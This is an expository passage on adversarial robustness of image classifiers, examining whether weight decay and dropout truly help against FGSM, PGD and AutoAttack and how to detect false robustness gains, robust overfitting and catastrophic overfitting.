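Weight decay keeps logits small, which can make FGSM more effective. Suppose a four-layer ReLU network without biases has a single sigmoid output and a margin of 20 on an image of the first class. Shrinking all its weights by 10% reduces the margin to 13.1 without moving the decision boundary. The error signal, which previously rounded to zero, is now about −2 × 10⁻⁶. FGSM can therefore attack an image that it previously left unchanged, and the network looks less robust although its decisions are the same. If weight decay also moves the boundary away from the image, FGSM alone can understate that gain or miss it.

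*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) tested weight decay against both FGSM and ten-step PGD, using convolutional networks with nine hidden layers.

| Dataset and ε | Weight decay | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32/255 (0.125) | none | 99.4% | 89.1% | 44.8% |
| MNIST, 32/255 (0.125) | 0.0002 | 99.4% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
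| CIFAR-10, 4/255 (0.016) | none | 84.0% | 32.4% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 (0.016) | 0.0005 | 84.3% | 26.5% | 11.0% |

On MNIST, weight decay produced a gain of 15 points under PGD but a loss of 0.9 points under FGSM, so someone who ran only FGSM would conclude that it does nothing or does slight harm. Roth and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, but if their networks varied about as much between training runs as Guo and colleagues' LeNet-5 did, the gain is too large to be chance, while the loss could be. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, also needed changes about 30% larger to fool the MNIST network with weight decay.

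FGSM's single long step seems more likely than saturation to be the main reason for this disagreement. A zero gradient would usually have stopped PGD too, yet PGD fooled the plain network on more than half of the images. The evidence for weight decay is therefore stronger on MNIST than FGSM suggests, but not on CIFAR-10's colour photographs, where weight decay at this setting lowered accuracy by about six points under both attacks.

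Other regularizers can gain from the opposite error, by making FGSM work less well. An example is a penalty on the input gradient of the loss. For a two-class network, Guo and colleagues show that this penalty is proportional to

(1 − p)²ν²

where p is the probability of the correct class and ν is the L2 norm of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Training can reduce it by making the network less sensitive, which lowers ν, or more confident, which raises p. If all the logits double and the margin goes from 5 to 10, ν doubles too and the decision boundary does not move. But the penalty becomes more than 5,000 times smaller. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty partly by becoming overconfident, and overconfidence can cause saturation.

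In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made text classifiers appear more robust by changing only their confidence. They multiplied the logits of a trained film-review classifier by a large constant, which left its clean accuracy at 88.96% but raised its accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 20.42% to 59.29%. Most of the gain disappeared when they rescaled the logits to normal confidence.

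Extreme underconfidence also raised accuracy under this attack, to 25.17%. That should not happen with FGSM on a two-class image classifier, because shrinking the error signal does not change its sign unless it rounds to zero. The small logits that weight decay produces are therefore unlikely to create a false gain under FGSM.

Dropout does less than weight decay to prevent overconfidence, since its implicit penalty shrinks as predictions become more confident. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, training with dropout cut the success rate of targeted FGSM by nearly half but barely changed that of JSMA. Zero gradients may have weakened FGSM on the dropout network, or dropout may help against small changes to many pixels but not against large changes to a few. Counting zero gradients in the networks trained with and without dropout would help distinguish these explanations.

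The adaptive dropout of Ke and colleagues did better, beating a network without dropout on Fashion-MNIST by about 18 points under both FGSM and ten-step PGD. The gain therefore did not depend on a one-step attack, although saturation could still have affected both results.

### Checks that expose a false gain

Anyone comparing a regularized network with a plain one should run the same checks on both:

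- Run PGD at the same ε, with many steps and several random starting points. A gain that appears only under FGSM is probably false.
- Count the zero entries in the gradients and the images that the attack returned unchanged. For a network with a single sigmoid output, do this separately for each class.
- Divide all the logits by a constant and repeat the attack. Division does not change any decision, so if accuracy under attack falls, the earlier figure was too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, exposed a false result on CIFAR-10 this way. Yu and colleagues recompute the scale for each image at every step. With two classes, their formula gives the least rounding error when the rescaled margin is about 1.28.
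- Attack the difference between the logits, and aim at each wrong class in turn.
- Increase ε until the attack always succeeds. Accuracy that rises along the way, or stays above chance on MNIST when ε exceeds 0.5, means that the attack is failing.
- Try attacks that do not use the network's own gradients, such as transfer attacks and random searches. If they fool more images than the white-box attack does, the gradients are misleading.
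- If dropout stays on at test time, average the gradient over many random draws.
- Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

No single loss gives the strongest attack on every network. On five adversarially trained MNIST networks, Yu and colleagues found that 100-step PGD was slightly weaker with a difference of logits than with the ordinary loss. Combining different attacks had a larger effect. At ε = 0.3, one of these networks had 95.09% accuracy under PGD with the ordinary loss and 91.40% under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that Yu and colleagues call the de facto standard for measuring robustness.

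Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the usual recommendation for PGD is at least 1,000 steps. Running 1,000 steps on all 10,000 MNIST test images takes about as much computation as 170 passes through the training set, which is practical for a small network.

In practice, PGD usually needs much less computation, because an attacker can stop as soon as an image is misclassified. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended photograph classifier at ε = 4/255. They also stopped PGD when it returned to an earlier perturbation, because with a fixed step size it would repeat the same cycle forever. This reduced the computation by up to 96% on some networks without changing the measured accuracy.

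## Whether the regularizers help once a network is adversarially trained

In a network trained only on clean images, any extra robustness has to come from the weight decay or dropout itself. Adversarial training uses attacked images, which already push the decision boundary away from the training examples. Adding a regularizer can help the network stay robust on new images or keep training from breaking down. A regularizer that helps in either way could still give no protection to a network trained on clean images.

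Researchers sometimes cite a result on one of these questions as if it answered the other, as Sardar and colleagues did with Vivek and Babu's paper on dropout in adversarial training. Vivek and Babu also trained some MNIST networks on clean images only, and there dropout gave no significant gain under PGD at ε = 0.3. This is weak evidence against dropout, because the attack was strong enough to reduce the same network without dropout to 0.01% accuracy, and dropout could still help at ε = 0.05. But the result does not support Sardar and colleagues' finding either.

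### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly and that this makes them less robust. The sceptics' main argument was about ordinary networks, which they said are fragile even when they barely overfit, so reducing overfitting would not make them robust.

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on PGD images from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on test images under the same ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on the attacked training images kept improving. They call this decline robust overfitting. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a researcher who tracked only clean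 accuracy would miss the problem.

They found the same pattern on three other datasets. The worst case was ImageNet, where they continued training a published network. Its accuracy at ε = 4/255 peaked at 37.3% and ended at 14.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. The researcher sets aside some training images, measures the network's accuracy on attacked versions of them during training, and keeps the weights that did best. Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with several regularizers on an 18-layer residual network, tuning the strength of each regularizer. The table shows their results as accuracy under PGD at 8/255, converted from error rates.

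| Method | Final accuracy | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty | 44.8% or 48.6% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |

The paper gives two different final figures for the L2 penalty and two values for its best coefficient, 0.005 and 0.05. Whichever L2 figure is right, both the L1 and L2 penalties did clearly worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Stronger penalties removed the overfitting, but only by preventing the network from fitting the training images well.

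Adding the L2 penalty to early stopping hardly changed the best accuracy under attack, which was 53.6% with the penalty and 53.3% without it. The penalty may have improved clean accuracy, which was 85.1% for the best L2 checkpoint and 81.8% for the early-stopped network. Those figures come from the table with the doubtful L2 entry, so they need checking.

Rice and colleagues did not include dropout in this comparison. The closest method they tested was cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image. Cutout reduced robust overfitting more than either penalty did but did not beat early stopping.

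The early-stopped network already had a weight decay of 0.0005, and the L2 search started at that value and went up. The experiment therefore tested whether extra weight decay can replace early stopping. It did not test less than the usual amount, so the results don't show that weight decay is useless in adversarial training.

### Small changes in weight decay

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested lower values in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by PGD at 8/255, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. The second network in the table has layers twice as wide as the first.

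| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor 10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Width factor 10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| Width factor 10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

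Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the narrower network's accuracy by about seven points under PGD and nearly six under AutoAttack, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Doubling the width at a decay of 0.0005 added only about one point under AutoAttack. Since the gain from weight decay also appears under AutoAttack, it is unlikely to come from a weakness in PGD.

These results are compatible with those of Rice and colleagues. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 helps a great deal, and raising it further adds little, which matches the earlier result from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*.

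Overfitting is part of the reason. Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first, but their accuracy under attack also began to fall sooner. But a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate early, before overfitting set in. They also plotted slices of the decision boundary, which lay farther from the images at 0.0005 than at 0.0001. Tanay and Griffin predicted this effect of weight decay for ordinary training, but the resemblance is loose because Pang and colleagues' networks use batch normalization, which cancels much of the direct effect of smaller weights. In these networks, weight decay probably acts partly by changing how large each update is relative to the weights.

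The gain from weight decay depends on the training method. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by two to four points. With a fast method that trains on one-step attacks for 15 epochs, the same change added about one point. The best value also depends on the activation function. With some alternatives to ReLU, 0.0005 made the network much worse, and Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 instead.

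This sensitivity complicates comparisons between defenses. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 adversarial training papers that used CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. A new defense trained at 0.0005 could beat an older one trained at 0.0002 only because of the difference in decay.

The choice of optimizer can also change the amount of decay. Pang and colleagues found that an 18-layer network reached 42.39% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with AdamW, against 48.51% with gradient descent with momentum. The initial learning rate was 0.0001 for AdamW and 0.1 for gradient descent. If they left the decay coefficient at 0.0005 for both, AdamW shrank the weights only a thousandth as much per update, which is practically no weight decay. That may explain some of the six-point gap.

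### A decay coefficient that changes at each step

A fixed weight decay coefficient may be a poor compromise, because the loss gradient changes size during training. In a search on CIFAR-10, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023, *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*) found robust overfitting with small coefficients and underfitting with large ones. Even the best fixed value, 0.00089, did not fully prevent robust overfitting.

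In each update, the loss on the attacked images, J, pulls on the weights with a strength of ‖∇J‖, and the penalty pulls with a strength of λ‖w‖. Ghiasi and colleagues choose a ratio r between the two and keep it constant, which means recomputing the coefficient at every step t:

λₜ = r · ‖∇J‖ / ‖w‖

Their best ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.022, so the penalty's gradient was always about 2.2% as large as the loss gradient. If the loss gradient has norm 0.3 and the weights have norm 6, the coefficient is 0.0011. If the gradient norm later shrinks to 0.1 while the weights stay the same, the coefficient falls to 0.00037. They also smooth the coefficient slightly from one step to the next. The extra computation is negligible, since training already produces the gradient and the weights.

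They argue that this weakens the penalty when the loss is nearly flat, where a fixed penalty would keep shrinking the weights at the expense of the fit. It also strengthens the penalty when the gradient is large, which should discourage early overfitting.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the adaptive method with the best fixed coefficient on six datasets. They trained every network on seven-step PGD images with early stopping. The table shows the results at ε = 8/255.

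| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31% | 87.08% | 45.19% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15% | 61.39% | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87% | 48.46% | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.04% | 93.04% | 44.16% | 47.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.96% | 85.42% | 78.73% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | 90.98% | 90.39% | 32.35% | 39.22% |

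The adaptive method was more robust on all six datasets and had better clean accuracy on five. The gain was smallest, half a point, on Fashion-MNIST, the dataset most like MNIST. The adaptive networks also had much smaller weights, with a norm of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 against 35.6 for the fixed coefficient. On that dataset, the adaptive network had a lower value of the loss used to train the fixed-coefficient network, 0.08 against 0.58. So the fixed method had not found the best weights for that loss, and some of the gain may come from easier optimization.

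The CIFAR-10 gain of nearly five points is less impressive when compared with Pang and colleagues' results. Their network, trained with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005, had 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.03% for the adaptive network. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Pang and colleagues used a somewhat deeper network and Ghiasi and colleagues held out a tenth of the training images. The learning rate schedule may also matter, since Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate smoothly, and Rice and colleagues had found that smooth schedules reach a lower peak robust accuracy than a sudden cut. The adaptive method seems to improve on a fixed coefficient under the same schedule, but ordinary weight decay with a well-chosen schedule may do as well.

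Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) report a far larger gain in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*. They combined adversarial training with weight regularization and report that the loss of accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.93% to 0.00%. This comparison covers the whole method, so it does not isolate what the penalty added to adversarial training. A loss of zero should also be checked for a false gain, as described earlier, because Pang and colleagues' best networks still lost about 30 points under PGD at 8/255.

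### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on PGD images is slow because each update needs several gradient calculations to make the attack. Training on FGSM images needs only one, but it can end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses all its resistance to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises.

Vivek and Babu trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It had 94.04% accuracy on clean images, 98.54% under FGSM and 0.09% under seven-step PGD. The higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images shows that the FGSM attack was not working.

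Vivek and Babu tracked the failure on MNIST by dividing the loss on FGSM images by the loss on the same images before the attack. A working attack raises the loss, so this ratio should stay above 1. In FGSM training it rose, then dropped quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, FGSM produced images that were easier for the network than the originals, so the network was no longer training on real attacks. Meanwhile, the network's loss was growing on FGSM images computed on a separate, normally trained network. Vivek and Babu concluded that the network had overfitted to its own FGSM images early in training. With PGD training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

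Rice and colleagues point out that catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting are separate problems. Running PGD on the training images detects catastrophic overfitting, because the network fails there too, but it doesn't detect robust overfitting, in which the network loses robustness only on test images. Preventing catastrophic overfitting also doesn't prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues made the FGSM step smaller, their network no longer collapsed, but its accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% as training continued.

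### Dropout after every nonlinear layer

If overfitting causes the collapse, dropout is a natural remedy. Earlier researchers had tried it in FGSM training without success, and Vivek and Babu thought it failed because of where it was placed. Convolutional networks usually have dropout only after the fully connected layers near the output. Vivek and Babu put it after every nonlinear layer, including the convolutional ones.

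They compared the two placements on MNIST at a range of fixed dropout rates, using a 40-step PGD attack at ε = 0.3. With the usual placement, FGSM training produced no significant robustness at any dropout rate. With dropout after every nonlinear layer, accuracy under PGD rose with the dropout rate, peaking at a rate of 0.4. At higher rates, both PGD accuracy and clean accuracy fell because the network began to underfit.

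A good dropout rate is hard to know in advance, so Vivek and Babu's final method starts with a high rate and lowers it steadily to zero. On MNIST, they lowered it from 0.8 to zero over the first half of training and used no dropout in the second half. The table compares this schedule with other training methods on the same network.

| Training on MNIST | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Seconds per epoch |
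|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.24% | 11.65% | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| FGSM images | 99.34% | 89.04% | 0.17% | 4.1 |
| FGSM images with scheduled dropout | 98.89% | 94.78% | 88.51% | 4.3 |
| PGD images | 98.41% | 95.56% | 92.08% | 53 |

Scheduled dropout raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 88.51%, within four points of PGD training, which took twelve times as long per epoch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, scheduled dropout gave 45.66% under PGD, close to the 47.23% from PGD training, though its clean accuracy fell to 82.01%. The results are averages over three runs, and accuracy barely changed when Vivek and Babu gave PGD more steps. In their MNIST tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 2.32 to fool the network with scheduled dropout, 1.66 for the network trained on clean images and 0.80 for the one trained on FGSM images without dropout.

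This is the largest benefit from dropout in these experiments, but most of the robustness comes from the FGSM images. Dropout keeps those images useful by preventing the network from learning to defeat the attack that produces them. That explains why the same dropout placement could make such a difference here when Vivek and Babu could detect none in ordinary training.

### Why an L2 penalty did not prevent the collapse

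So far, weight decay doesn't appear to prevent the collapse, even though it also reduces overfitting. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 in their long FGSM training runs on CIFAR-10, and the network still collapsed until they reduced the step size.

An L2 penalty also failed in the 2026 study *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from a random starting point, with a budget of 16/255. Without a remedy, the network collapsed in the 13th epoch and finished with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD.

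They had noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the others in their layer, so they designed a penalty for these outliers. It multiplies each weight's deviation from the layer's average absolute weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the deviation. If the average is 0.01, the factor is about 0.0001 for a weight of 0.02, which the penalty barely affects, and about 55 for a weight of 0.15. An L2 penalty pulls the larger weight toward zero only 7.5 times as hard as the smaller one, so a coefficient high enough to shrink the outliers would also shrink the ordinary weights.

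With the outlier penalty, training stayed stable in all three runs, and final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 36.21%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 15.70%, though the budget was twice the usual size. This penalty's success suggests that the L2 penalty failed because it acts on the wrong weights. A much stronger L2 penalty might still prevent the collapse, but Rice and colleagues' experiments with PGD training suggest that it would make the network underfit.

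These results suggest that dropout is better than an L2 penalty at keeping FGSM training stable, provided that dropout follows every nonlinear layer. But the comparison is indirect, because Vivek and Babu trained their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and the 2026 study used 16/255, where the collapse may be harder to prevent.
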